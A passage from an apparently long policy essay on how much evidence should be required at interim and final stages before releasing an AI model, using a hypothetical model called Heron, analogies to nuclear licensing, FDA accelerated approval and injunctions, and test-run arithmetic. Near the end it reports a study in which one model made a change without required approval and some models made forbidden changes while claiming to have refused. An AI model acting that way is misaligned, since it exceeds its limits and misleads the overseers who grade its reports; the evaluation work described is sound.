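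A decision-maker can also control how quickly exposure grows. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning about a technology by scaling it up, which can irreversibly spread a dangerous technology, from learning by waiting, which delays the benefits. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend capping how fast the technology may grow and adjusting the cap as information arrives. They prove that this gives the best worst-case guarantee in their model. For Heron, such a cap might allow 500 users in the first month and 2,000 in the second, with a larger increase only if the logs supported it.

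The case for a lower interim bar assumes that a "no" at the final determination can still prevent most of the harm. If the company publishes Heron's weights at the interim stage, it has already made the release decision and cannot reverse it, so the 1% ceiling applies at once. A final test afterwards would only add to the cost.

Sharing the weights privately is not much better. Suppose 500 researchers receive copies, and each has only a 1-in-1,000 chance of leaking theirs. The chance of at least one leak is about 39%. If a leak causes the full harm, the interim ceiling falls from 14.5% to about 1.9%.

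Access through the company's servers is easier to reverse, but users keep what they learn from the model. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) similarly treats research and development as irreversible because people who have learned to build bombs will always know how. If a user obtains instructions for a dangerous pathogen from Heron, the user will still have them after the company closes the account. The company can keep a cyber test mostly reversible by restricting it to sealed networks, but it may have no comparable way to let outside users explore dangerous biology.

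**A discriminating final test.** Suppose the final test still passes 90% of safe models but catches only half of dangerous ones. Passing it would then reduce Heron's odds of being dangerous by less than half, so Heron must be almost safe enough to release before the test begins. A developer who defends weak interim evidence by promising more tests later should therefore have to show how often those tests catch dangerous models. The 95% figure must also hold for dangerous models that have already passed the interim check. If the final test largely repeats the interim one, dangerous models that passed the interim check are likely to pass the final test too.

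Kaplow recommends that a cheap and informative step usually come first, since a bad result then saves the expense of the later ones. A test that produces a great deal of interesting information is still a poor choice for the first stage if its result would rarely justify stopping. Splitting the process also adds cost. In his example, one combined inquiry costs 10 and two separate inquiries cost 6 each, so stopping after the first saves only 4. For Heron, an afternoon of automated tests for bomb-making instructions should come before weeks of expert work, but a regulator might reasonably combine two tests that need the same experts and equipment.

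The calculation assumes that a model which fails the final test doesn't get released. By then, the company may have customers waiting and a launch date, which could make refusing harder. If the decision-maker releases one failed model in ten anyway, the interim ceiling drops from 14.5% to about 5.6%. If it releases half of them, the ceiling drops to 1.7%, about the same as for a test that misses half of dangerous models. If it never refuses, continuing is worth 0.95 − 100p and the ceiling is 0.95%. This is slightly stricter than the ceiling for immediate release because the company still has to pay for the final test, even though the result won't affect the decision.

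This is an example of Kaplow's argument that the stages depend on one another. If a later stage is too lenient, an earlier one should often be stricter to compensate. But he argues that making an earlier stage more lenient because a later one is too strict can waste money on cases that will end anyway. Suppose Heron's final panel is so cautious that it approves only 4% of safe models. Even for a model that is certainly safe, continuing gains an expected 0.04 units and costs 0.05, so the interim check should stop every model until the panel changes its standard.

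### Why the bar need not rise from stage to stage

Kaplow gives reasons to doubt that, as a general rule, the bar should rise as a case goes on. Lawyers generally assume that it should, so that a complaint survives dismissal easily, survives summary judgment with more difficulty, and needs the most support to win at trial. There is some support for a rising bar, because the tribunal knows more at a later stage, so further information is likely to add less and there is less reason to continue just to learn more. But less of the total cost also remains to be paid by then, which favours continuing.

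Heron's compulsory final test shows how this can reverse the usual order. Suppose the law requires a test that takes so long that newer models overtake Heron and 0.88 of the 1 unit of benefit is lost. The interim ceiling is then 0.34%, so at p = 0.5% the interim check should stop Heron, because the expected gain from testing it is smaller than the loss. Yet if Heron had already taken the test and still had a 0.5% chance of being dangerous, the final determination should release it, because the loss would already have happened. Kaplow says that needing stronger evidence to reach a trial than to win one may seem jarring but is "hardly illogical".

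This result depends on the test being compulsory. If the decision-maker could skip it, it would release Heron immediately at p = 0.5% and gain an expected 0.5 units. The loss from testing must also exceed about 0.84 units before the interim ceiling falls below 1%, so an ordinary evaluation lasting a few weeks would be unlikely to have this effect. The calculation usually gives a lower interim bar when the loss from testing is small compared with the benefit of release and the test is accurate enough to catch most dangerous models. The developer or regulator has to provide evidence that a particular test meets these conditions.

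The falling cost also matters within a single stage. Suppose limited access brings 5% of the full harm over eight weeks, so the ceiling for starting is 7.9%. After four weeks, half the cost and half the exposure are in the past. If the result still arrives only at the end, the ceiling for finishing is about 10.5%. A regulator could therefore refuse to let a model start at 9% but allow one that has reached 9% after four weeks to finish. The remaining four weeks cost less and carry less risk than the full eight, regardless of the money already spent.

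A "higher" bar is also hard to define when the stages weigh different things. Kaplow shows mathematically that the final decision in a court case can use one cut-off for the strength of the evidence, but earlier decisions generally can't, because the cost of continuing differs from case to case. It may be right to continue a weak case that needs one cheap document and drop a stronger one that needs years of investigation. Likewise, a model with a 10% chance of danger should proceed to a final test that costs 0.05, while a model with a 0.5% chance should not proceed to a compulsory one that costs 0.88. A regulator that published a single interim percentage for all models would get one of these decisions wrong.

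Kaplow concludes that the conventional view, that earlier stages should have a lower bar, is hard to endorse as even approximately correct in most settings. But his conclusion is about courts, where continuing a case also affects deterrence, so it should not count as evidence against a lower interim bar for AI models. He also says that putting cheap, informative steps first tends to make the best bar lower at the beginning and higher at the end than it would otherwise be. The designers of a release process can therefore help justify a lower interim bar by putting such steps first.

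### Stopping a model temporarily on weaker evidence of danger

A regulator may also want to hold a model briefly on evidence too weak to justify refusing release permanently. For Heron, permanent refusal makes sense only if p is above 1%, but holding it for the final test is better than releasing it if p is above the lower threshold of 0.16%. If p is between those figures, Heron is worth holding for eight weeks if the test can take place, even though it would be safe enough to release if nothing more could be learned.

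The same reasoning applies to a model that the public already uses, as long as the company can withdraw it. Suppose a security firm's report raises Heron's estimated chance of being dangerous to 0.5%. If B and H now stand for the benefit and harm still to come, leaving Heron available is worth 0.5 units, withdrawing it for good is worth zero, and withdrawing it for the test and restoring it if it passes is worth about 0.82.

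Doctors make similar choices. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing* observes that clinicians may treat a patient for malaria even when it isn't very likely, because the disease can kill and quick action matters. They want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion, because the treatment is so toxic. A temporary stop can rest on weak evidence only if, like malaria treatment, it is urgent and does little harm when it turns out to be unnecessary.

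The first limit is therefore a time limit. The table shows how the threshold for a temporary stop changes with the combined cost of the stop and the test.

| Cost of stopping and testing | Chance of danger needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.16% |
| 0.30 | 0.42% |
| 0.80 | 0.96% |

A stop that lasts for most of a model's useful life needs almost as much evidence as a permanent refusal, because it does almost as much harm if the model is safe. Each order should expire on a fixed date unless the regulator justifies renewing it, and renewal should depend on what the investigation has found. If Heron starts with a 0.5% chance of being dangerous and passes the final test, that chance falls to about 0.03%, so the original suspicion can't justify another stop. If the regulator hasn't investigated, the stop no longer serves the purpose that justified accepting weaker evidence.

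The regulator also has to show why it can't investigate while people continue to use the model. Suppose a two-week stop would lose 0.02 units of benefit if Heron is safe and prevent 4 units of harm if Heron is dangerous. By the same formula that gives the ceiling for release, stopping is better when p is above 0.02 / (0.02 + 4), or about 0.5%. If a dangerous Heron would do only 0.1 units of harm in that time, p must be above about 17%. The size of the eventual catastrophe is not enough to justify an immediate stop if little harm is likely before the investigation ends.

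A narrower order can rest on weaker evidence. If the concern is that Heron can write attack code, the company might switch off only Heron's ability to run programs. If this prevents the same 4 units of harm but loses only 0.005 units of benefit, the threshold falls from 0.5% to about 0.12%.

All these figures are for a model in general use. For the 500 users, the threshold for a pause must be consistent with the threshold for admission, so it must be at least as high as the ceiling for staying in the test. It should also rise as the remaining exposure falls.

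Low thresholds produce many false alarms. If a regulator stops 200 public models that each have a 0.5% chance of being dangerous, it should expect 199 of them to be safe. Stopping them can still be right, just as it can be right to evacuate a building for a fire alarm even though most people who leave are in no danger. But the regulator will seem to have been wrong almost every time, and developers will reasonably ask who is checking its judgement.

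Kaplow also warns that governments may pursue political opponents and that ambitious officials may choose targets for publicity. An investigation can do great damage even if the authorities eventually drop the case. He traces the grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether a serious criminal charge may go ahead, to such concerns. A comparable protection for developers would be a quick review by someone outside the agency that issued the order, with the evidence and reasons in writing. Allan Erbsen, reviewing the article for Jotwell in 2013, notes that Kaplow's calculations omit the values lawyers call procedural justice. A developer might have a claim to a hearing on those grounds even if the hearing rarely changed the result.

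The calculation should also include damage caused by the order. Suppose some of Heron's customers never return after a two-week stop, so that the loss from stopping a safe model is 0.2 units instead of 0.02. The threshold then rises from 0.5% to about 4.8%. A regulator that wants to act on weak evidence therefore has to make its orders easy to undo, for instance by stating publicly that a stop is not a finding of danger and by restoring access on the day the model passes.

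## What happened when courts and other regulators accepted weaker evidence first?

The ceilings calculated for Heron use invented figures, but American regulators and judges have made real two-stage decisions for decades. Nuclear regulators let a company build a reactor before anyone has shown that it will be safe to run. The FDA, the US drug regulator, lets companies sell some drugs before anyone has shown that patients benefit. Judges can order people to stop an activity before a trial decides whether it is lawful.

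| | Nuclear licensing | Accelerated drug approval | Preliminary injunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What weaker evidence permits | Building the reactor | Selling the drug | A temporary court order |
| Bar at the first stage | Reasonable assurance that open safety questions will have answers and that the proposed plant can run without undue risk | An effect on a marker that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit | Likely success at trial and likely irreparable harm, with hardship and the public interest favouring an order |
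| Bar at the final stage | Reasonable assurance that running the finished plant will not endanger the public | A trial that verifies the benefit | Proof of the claim at trial |
| If the later proof never comes | The reactor can't run | The drug stays on sale until the FDA or the company withdraws it | The order ends |

### Building a reactor before showing that it is safe

Under Part 50 of the US nuclear regulations (10 CFR Part 50), a company needs a construction permit from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and, later, an operating licence. It can apply for the permit with an unfinished design. According to the text of the rule on FindLaw, the NRC may grant the permit if it finds that:

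- the company has described the proposed design, including its main engineering criteria and safety features;
- the missing technical information can reasonably wait, and the company will supply it in a final safety report;
- the company will carry out a research programme reasonably designed to settle any open questions about the safety features;
- there is reasonable assurance that the answers will come before the deadline for completing the plant, and that the plant can run at that site without undue risk to the public.

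The permit approves the safety of a design feature only if the company asks for that approval and the NRC includes it. Before the plant can run, the company must file the complete safety report, and the NRC must find reasonable assurance that the final design will not endanger the public. *Issuance of operating license*, in the online federal code of regulations (eCFR), also requires the NRC to find that the company has substantially completed the plant in line with its permit and will run it according to the rules.

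The NRC must have "reasonable assurance" at both stages, and neither rule expresses that standard as a percentage. But at the construction stage the NRC judges a proposed design and a plan for answering the remaining questions, while at the operating stage it judges a finished plant.

While a hearing on its operating licence is pending, a company can ask to take an intermediate step and test the plant at no more than 1% of full power. The official in charge must still make the ordinary safety findings on every disputed point, but only as they apply to the low-power test. The company has less to prove because the test is less dangerous, but the standard of proof is the same.

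The two-stage approach reached the US Supreme Court in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). In January 1956 the company applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which produces more nuclear fuel than it uses, on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from Detroit. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then licensed reactors, issued a provisional construction permit that August. It held no public hearing, and its advisory committee had been at best noncommittal about whether the reactor would be safe to run.

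Three labour unions objected. The Commission held long hearings and kept the permit in force, but it told the company that an operating licence would require greater assurance of safety. An appeals court set the permit aside in 1960. It held that the Commission had to make the same definite finding of safety before construction as before operation.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision. Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, noted that the regulation allowed a first finding based on incomplete information about a reactor of the "general type" proposed. He thought the distinction was justified because reactor technology was changing fast, and engineers might find a solution during construction to a problem that had seemed unsolvable in 1956. The Commission had used the same procedure for all nine of its provisional permits for developmental power reactors, and the congressional committee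 that oversaw it had never suggested a change.

The unions also feared that the Commission could not ignore the company's enormous investment when deciding whether to license operation. Brennan replied that the company was building at its own risk and might never receive a licence. The Commission's lawyers conceded that it had no authority to consider the money spent. Even with a licence, the company would have to raise the reactor's power in steps, with a public hearing at each one.

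Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, dissented, writing that "when millions have been invested, the momentum is on the side of the applicant". He expected that the company would want to save its investment and that no agency would want to be responsible for a "white elephant". He also quoted the Commission's own finding that nobody had positively established that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of releasing significant radioactive material.

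Senator Hubert Humphrey had raised the same worry about investment when Congress debated the law in 1954. Industry witnesses had the opposite complaint, that a company might spend large sums on a reactor and then be unable to run it. Congress still left the power to refuse in place, which supports Brennan's reading of the law. But Douglas was concerned about how officials would use that power. A rule against considering the investment is hard to enforce, because an official can give a finished plant the benefit of the doubt without mentioning money.

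The reactor, Fermi 1, received permission to operate and started up in 1963. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the fuel melted. The accident did not cause a dangerous release outside the plant. The reactor restarted in 1970 and closed permanently in 1972.

This history is weak evidence about the two-stage process, although it is sometimes told as showing that the unions were right. The accident happened after the Commission had made its final safety finding, so it counts at least as much against that finding as against the construction permit. One licence also cannot show whether the investment influenced the Commission, because we would need to know how it treated equally doubtful reactors on which nobody had yet spent much money.

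The NRC later gave companies a way to settle more questions before building. *Early Site Permits; Standard Design Certifications; and Combined Licenses* (1989) added a route, Part 52, that includes a single licence for construction and operation. The aim was to resolve safety and environmental issues early and to encourage standard designs, according to the NRC's *Limited Work Authorizations for Nuclear Power Plants* (2007). Under the US Code (2020), a company can get the combined licence only if its application contains enough information to support it.

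The two-step route still exists alongside it. Part 53, a newer set of nuclear rules, repeats the construction-permit test almost word for word, according to the copy on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations. A company with a well-developed design can therefore seek a decision on most safety questions before it spends money on construction. If the design is unfinished, the company can start on weaker evidence and risk being refused later.

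### Selling a drug before showing that it helps

A drug trial can take years to show whether patients live longer. Researchers can instead use a *surrogate endpoint*, an earlier measurement such as a laboratory result or a scan showing that a tumour has shrunk. Since 1992 the FDA has been able to give *accelerated approval* to a drug for a serious condition if the drug's effect on a surrogate endpoint is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a *confirmatory trial* to verify that benefit. Policy & Medicine's *HHS OIG Reviews FDA's Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab* (2025) notes that neither the FDA nor federal law defines "reasonably likely".

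The early evidence behind accelerated approvals is often weak. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) examined 133 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs that had since been either converted to regular approval or withdrawn. In 68% of the main trials, every patient received the drug, so there was no comparison group. The median trial had 130 patients. Most trials measured how often tumours responded to treatment, and only two used survival as their main outcome.

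Cancer drugs account for more than 80% of accelerated approvals, so their record is a good guide to how the pathway has worked. Tibau and colleagues counted "indications", meaning uses of a drug for a particular disease, because the FDA can approve one drug for several. Of the 167 cancer indications with accelerated approval from 1992 to 2022, these were the outcomes by August 2024:

| Outcome | Indications | Share |
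|---|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 102 | 61% |
| Withdrawn | 31 | 19% |
| Still awaiting a decision | 34 | 20% |

Including more recent approvals, there were 200 indications by August 2024. Of these, 105 had regular approval, 31 had been withdrawn, and 64 were undecided. Withdrawals made up 23% of the decided cases.

A withdrawal rate of 23% does not by itself show that the first bar was too low. By the drug-approval study's figures for pancreatic cancer, even a drug that probably doesn't work can be worth approving. But if 23% of released AI models turned out to be dangerous, that would be far above Heron's 1% ceiling for release. Most failed drugs also do less damage than a model that counts as dangerous in Heron's case. Of the 31 withdrawals, 12 were for lack of benefit, 9 were because the confirmatory data never appeared, and 10 involved concerns about safety, effectiveness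 or both.

Conversion to regular approval is also less conclusive than it sounds. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) reports that in more than half of accelerated approvals, companies relied on surrogate endpoints again to establish the benefit. A second trial that uses the same surrogate as the first cannot show whether that surrogate was misleading. The paper also cites earlier research on approvals from 1992 to 2017, in which only 20% of the cancer indications that the FDA considered verified had been shown to extend life. Some of the others may help patients in different ways.

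Naci and colleagues also estimated the effects of early access on people on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans. They looked at 90 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. About 179,000 people on Medicare received the drugs during the early-access period, 17% of them for a use that was later withdrawn. By the end of 2022, early access had added an estimated 76,000 years of life and cost Medicare an additional $20.1 billion.

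Three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, produced 68% of the extra years of life. Each extra year cost about $263,000 on average, but the cost ranged from about $26,000 for melanoma to $4.5 million for breast cancer. These figures support early access to a few outstanding drugs much more strongly than they support a low standard of evidence for all drugs. The FDA could have identified some of the weaker drugs at the start, because Tibau and colleagues found that the odds of withdrawal were 4.6 times as high for indications whose early trials showed little clinical benefit.

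### Does being on the market make refusal harder?

Both teams describe long delays in removing failed drugs. Some indications stayed on the market for months or years after their confirmatory trials had not shown a benefit. Tibau and colleagues found a median of 3.8 years from accelerated approval to withdrawal, compared with 3.1 years to regular approval. When no confirmatory trial was under way at approval, the median time to withdrawal was 7.3 years.

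The delays fit Douglas's warning, although he was writing about reactors. Once a drug is on sale, the company earns money from it, doctors get used to prescribing it, and some patients believe it is keeping them alive. Patients who can already get a drug also have less reason to join a trial where they might not receive it.

But the figures do not separate the effect of being on the market from other causes of delay. Confirmatory trials take time even when the regulator is willing to act, and drugs without one may differ in other ways from drugs whose trials are already running. The FDA's legal procedure was also slow. Drugs were still withdrawn, and 24 of the 31 withdrawals came in the five years before August 2024. The evidence therefore shows that withdrawing a drug after approval has often been slow, and it gives some reason to think that being on the market contributed, but it does not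 show how much.

Congress changed the procedure in December 2022 through the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*, which compares the American and Chinese systems, describes the old withdrawal process as lengthy and too constrained by law. The Act streamlined withdrawal for drugs whose later studies fail to confirm that they work, and the FDA set out the details in guidance in December 2024. Companies can still appeal, but on a faster timetable. The Act also lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants approval, which addresses the cases with the longest delays. Nearly all of the 167 approvals came before the Act, so their record can't show whether the Act works.

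Aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm, shows how much depends on the regulator's judgement at the first stage. The drug removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with the disease, but its two main trials gave conflicting results on whether it slowed patients' decline. According to RAPS's *OIG raises concerns about accelerated approval*, outside advisers to the FDA rejected the evidence in November 2020. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 anyway, using the reduction in amyloid as a surrogate endpoint.

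The FDA never made a final determination on aducanumab. AJMC (2025) reports that Medicare offered only limited coverage of the drug after journalists and Congress had uncovered off-the-books meetings between regulators and Biogen. Biogen withdrew the drug in January 2024, by which time patients had alternatives. Medicare's payment decision thus partly served as the check that the FDA's second stage should have provided. An AI developer that gives its model away, or has many private customers, might face no comparable check.

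The controversy led the US health department's inspector general to review 24 accelerated approvals. *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* identifies problems with three of them, including aducanumab. The FDA approved all three despite concerns from its reviewers, its advisory committees or both. For two, it also considered analyses that were not in the company's original plan, and adding analyses later makes it easier to find a favourable result by chance.

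Axios' *IG raises concern FDA accelerated approvals* (2025) took the result as a sign that the problems did not affect all accelerated approvals. That is fair, but three in 24 can't be used to estimate how common the problems are, since the investigators chose ten of the drugs because people they interviewed had raised concerns. The inspector general recommended that the FDA specify when an internal council must advise on an application. The FDA disagreed, and the recommendation was closed in May 2026 without being carried out.

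### Stopping an activity before a trial

A *preliminary injunction*, such as the one against the Texas border barriers, is a court order that lasts while a lawsuit continues. A judge has to decide whether to grant one before seeing all the evidence, which makes it the closest of these precedents to a provisional order against an AI model.

In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.*, Chief Justice Roberts (2008) set out the test that federal courts now use for preliminary injunctions. The party asking for the order must show that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that the order is in the public interest.

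Environmental groups argued that the US Navy's use of sonar in training exercises off California injured whales and other marine mammals, and that the Navy should have prepared a full environmental impact statement. A lower court ordered the Navy to shut down its sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards of a vessel, and to reduce the sonar's power in certain sea conditions. An appeals court upheld the order. It said that the "possibility" of irreparable harm was enough when the groups had a strong chance of winning the case.

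Roberts found that standard too lenient and required harm to be likely, but his decision did not depend on that correction. He wrote that even if the exercises were likely to injure the animals, the Navy's need for realistic training clearly outweighed that harm. He added that the groups were ultimately asking for an environmental statement, so winning the lawsuit would not entitle them to an end to sonar training. This made it harder to justify restricting the training in the meantime.

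Justice Ginsburg disagreed about the standard. She favoured a sliding scale, under which someone very likely to win could get an order even if harm was less likely.

A judge on a lower court had already expressed that kind of trade-off as a formula. Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, said that a judge should choose the course that minimises the cost of being mistaken. If P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, the judge should grant the order when

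P × (harm to the plaintiff from wrongly refusing it) > (1 − P) × (harm to the defendant from wrongly granting it).

Only irreparable harm counts, meaning harm that a later judgment could not make good. Harm to third parties can go on either side.

The case concerned a distributor of surgical staplers whose supplier had tried to end their contract. The distributor held stock worth between $10 million and almost $30 million, and it could not count on recovering its losses later because the supplier was insolvent. The supplier had some protection if the injunction proved mistaken, because the distributor had posted a $5 million bond to cover damages. Posner's court left the injunction in place.

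Posner's rule can justify taking Heron offline before the trial even when the regulator will probably lose. Suppose a regulator with a 10% chance of winning asks for an order that takes Heron offline until the trial. As in the earlier example of a stop that drives customers away, the loss is 4 units if the judge wrongly refuses the order and 0.2 units if the judge wrongly grants it. The expected loss is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 units from refusing and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 units from granting, so under the rule the judge should grant the order.

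Under *Winter*, the regulator would lose because it must be likely to succeed and has only a 10% chance. On these figures, the stricter test more than doubles the expected loss. But it protects better against exaggerated estimates of harm, which can distort Posner's formula as easily as the release formula. Posner acknowledged that judges usually cannot quantify the factors.

Other lawyers resisted the formula from the start. Posner had said it was "not offered as a new legal standard", but *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure* argued that it had changed the law anyway and reflected his wish to impose econometrics on every part of the law. Judge Will, in *Ball Memorial Hospital, Inc. v. Mutual Hospital Insurance*, described the sliding scale as a novelty and said the traditional test still applied. The formula explains clearly why weak evidence can justify a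 temporary order, but given this resistance, a regulator could not assume an American court would follow it.

Applying the formula to AI also requires care, because P is the probability of winning the lawsuit, which may be very different from the probability that the model is dangerous. If a developer has plainly failed to file a report that the law requires, the regulator might have a 95% chance of winning even though the model has only a 1% chance of being dangerous. As in the sonar case, the court might order the developer to file the report but let the model stay online.

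Injunctions are harder to evaluate in hindsight than drug approvals. Many lawsuits settle before a trial shows who was right, and an injunction can prevent the harm that would have shown whether it was needed.

### What carries over to AI models

The nuclear precedent gives the strongest support for accepting weaker evidence early, but only for a stage that exposes almost nobody to harm. A reactor under construction can't melt down, so a mistaken construction permit mainly wastes the company's money. The closest equivalent for Heron is more testing on sealed machines. Giving 500 users access is closer to the reactor's low-power test, for which the NRC requires the usual safety findings about low-power operation. Accelerated approval resembles a public launch with a promise of more tests, and such a launch of Heron would meet few of the conditions for a lower interim standard.

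A release process could also copy the default in nuclear licensing, where the company must stop or wait unless the regulator lets it proceed. A construction permit expires if the company misses its completion date, unless the regulator finds good cause to extend it, and a finished reactor stays off until the company has proved its case. Under accelerated approval, by contrast, a drug stays on sale even when its confirmatory trial is late. If Heron's limited access ended automatically after eight weeks, the company would have a strong reason to produce the final evidence on time, whereas it would lose nothing by delaying if access continued until someone objected.

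A drug normally remains the same substance throughout its trials, so later results are about the same product the FDA first approved. But a reactor's design develops during construction, so the NRC makes a new finding about the final design and checks the plant against the permit. AI models need the nuclear approach because a company might retrain a model like Heron, connect it to new tools or alter its safeguards between the interim check and the final determination. The early test results would then be from a different system. The company should have to list every change and show which results still hold, or repeat the tests.

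Money already spent could also influence the final decision on releasing an AI model. A construction permit comes before most of the spending on a reactor, but Heron's interim check comes after the company has paid for training, so some of the pressure that Douglas described is there from the start. A check before training would match the construction permit more closely. However, the pressure on the regulator could be weaker in some cases, because a developer that can't release a model may be able to improve it and apply again, or use what it learned in the next one, while an unlicensed reactor is worth little.

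An interim approval can at least state, as the reactor permit did, that the developer proceeds at its own risk and may never get permission to release. A stronger safeguard would be to have different people make the final decision, since they would have no earlier approval of their own to defend. The aducanumab case also suggests publishing the reviewers' objections before the decision, so that anyone who overrules them has to explain why.

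Pharmacies can stop dispensing a withdrawn drug, but nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public. A judge could still stop a planned publication, and under Posner's formula the permanence of the harm would be a reason to act on a lower probability. The supplier's bond is a less useful precedent. A developer could post a bond to cover harm from early access, but $5 million or even $5 billion would not compensate people for a pandemic.

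The other large difference is that AI companies develop new models in months. The dispute over the first stage of Fermi 1 lasted more than five years, from the 1956 application to the Supreme Court's 1961 decision, and cancer drugs that failed took a median of 3.8 years to leave the market. If withdrawing an AI model took that long, the developer would usually have replaced it by then, and most of the harm would already be done. A court issued the injunction over the surgical staplers 31 days after the supplier told dealers that the contract had ended. A regulator would need a procedure at least that fast to correct a mistaken AI release.

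## How much testing does a bar require, and what changes when tests are repeated?

The two-stage calculation assumed that Heron's final test catches 95% of dangerous models. To build such a test, someone has to decide what counts as a failure, how many times to run the model, and how many failures to allow.

### From a bar to a number of runs

Suppose each run gives Heron one task and either goes well or ends in a dangerous failure, such as deleting a customer's records. If Heron fails with probability q on each run and the runs are independent, the chance of no failures in n runs is

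(1 − q)ⁿ.

To be 95% confident that q is below 1%, testers need enough failure-free runs that a model with a 1% failure rate would produce them at most 5% of the time. For n runs, that means 0.99ⁿ must be at most 0.05, which takes 299 runs. The table gives the number of runs needed for other bars, assuming no failures.

| Failure rate to rule out | 80% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
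|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 161 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 1,609 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | about 16,000 | about 30,000 | about 46,000 |

Accepting 80% confidence instead of 95% at an interim check therefore saves a little under half the runs, while accepting a failure rate of 1% instead of 0.1% saves nine-tenths. If each run takes an expert a day, a regulator can save much more expert time by tolerating a higher failure rate during limited access, when 500 monitored users can do less damage, than by accepting lower confidence.

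A test that allows no failures also holds back many good models. A model that fails once in 500 runs, one-fifth of the rate allowed by a 1% bar, has only a 55% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. If the testers instead plan 773 runs and allow up to three failures, a pass still gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, and this model passes about 93% of the time. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), on testing AI systems for the conditions in which people will use them, likewise chooses the number of test cases by limiting both kinds of error, passing a bad system and failing a good one. It warns that collecting enough labelled cases usually takes a long time, and that existing test cases often don't match the mix of situations in real use.

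That mismatch matters because the formula assumes independent runs on representative tasks. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) ran nine models 2,128 times on tasks in a simulated business system. After each run, a program compared the database with its original state to find damage. The most capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, did damage on only one of the 20 tasks, where it made a change without the required board approval in 5 of 32 runs. A single run of that task would therefore miss the problem 84% of the time, and testers would need 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

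Averaged over all 20 tasks, the model's damage rate was about 0.8%, so it could meet a 1% bar and still be a bad choice for any job that involves such approvals. The rate on that task is uncertain because 5 failures in 32 runs are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 33%. Khurdi had also labelled the results for the newest models exploratory in advance.

Two other papers report tests that ran the same prompts many times. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), most prompts appeared free of failures for several models when each prompt was run three times. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) used 100 runs per prompt in its first phase and found failures in about 5.5% of runs from a small Google model, even at the setting that makes answers least random. The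 estimated failure rate was near zero after a few runs and stabilized only after a moderate number. The paper concludes that testing each prompt once understates the risk. That is true of any one prompt, but running many representative prompts once each still gives a fair estimate of the average failure rate, though it can't show which prompts are dangerous.

Test results also depend on how testers recognise failure. In Khurdi's study, one family of models made the forbidden change but wrote that it had refused. Anyone who graded those runs by reading the transcripts would have counted them as safe.

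### A failure rate is not the chance that a model is dangerous

A model with a 1% failure rate would have a 5% chance of producing 299 clean runs, as Heron did. This doesn't mean that there is only a 5% chance that Heron is dangerous, because the chance that Heron is such a model also depends on the base rate.

Suppose a dangerous model fails 1% of runs and a safe one almost never fails. A safe model is about 20 times as likely as a dangerous one to produce 299 clean runs. If Heron had a 10% chance of being dangerous before the test, 299 clean runs reduce that chance to about 0.55%, which is under the 1% ceiling for release. If it had a 50% chance, the same result reduces it only to about 4.7%.

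The 1% ceiling on p is also unrelated to a 1% limit on failures per run. The tolerable failure rate depends on how often people use the model and how bad each failure is. If Heron's 500 users each give it 20 tasks a day for eight weeks, it will do 560,000 tasks. At a failure rate of 0.01%, which takes about 30,000 clean runs to establish, the company should expect 56 failures. That would be a good record if the failures were badly worded emails, but a terrible one if each gave a criminal working attack code.

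Limited access can reveal failures too rare for the test team to find. A failure that happens once in 100,000 tasks would occur five or six times among the 500 users, while a test of 30,000 runs would miss it about 74% of the time.

Many tests measure a model's abilities instead of its failures. Ziosi and colleagues find little guidance on how to turn results from such tests into an estimate of risk.

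### Looking at the results early

Testers usually see results as they arrive, and extending a test in response can make the stated confidence too high. Suppose the company plans 299 runs and Heron fails once. The team notices that one failure in 473 runs would also have given 95% confidence, so it does another 174 runs, and none fail. Either test would be sound if the team had chosen it in advance. But switching after a failure gives a model that fails 1% of runs a second way to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

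Clinical statisticians have worked on this problem for decades. In a drug trial, they most want to avoid declaring that a useless drug works. For Heron, the equivalent mistake is clearing a dangerous model. If researchers test at the 5% level halfway through a trial and again at the end, without correction, the chance of a false positive is 8.3%, according to the tables in the University of Washington's *Interim Monitoring* (2023). It rises to 14.2% with five equally spaced tests and 19.3% with ten. These figures count false findings in both directions, so a regulator who cared only about false clearances would start at 2.5% with one test and reach about 4% with two.

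Lakens, in *Sequential Analysis*, distinguishes this kind of optional stopping from a properly planned sequential test, in which researchers can look early and stop early but raise the bar at each look so that the total chance of a false positive stays at 5%. The bar is usually a z-score, which measures how far a result is from what a useless drug would produce on average, in units of typical chance variation. The table shows two common ways to set the bar for a trial with one look halfway through and one at the end.

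| Rule | z-score needed halfway | z-score needed at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Single test at the end | No early look | 1.96 |
| Pocock | 2.18 | 2.18 |
| O'Brien-Fleming | 2.80 | 1.98 |

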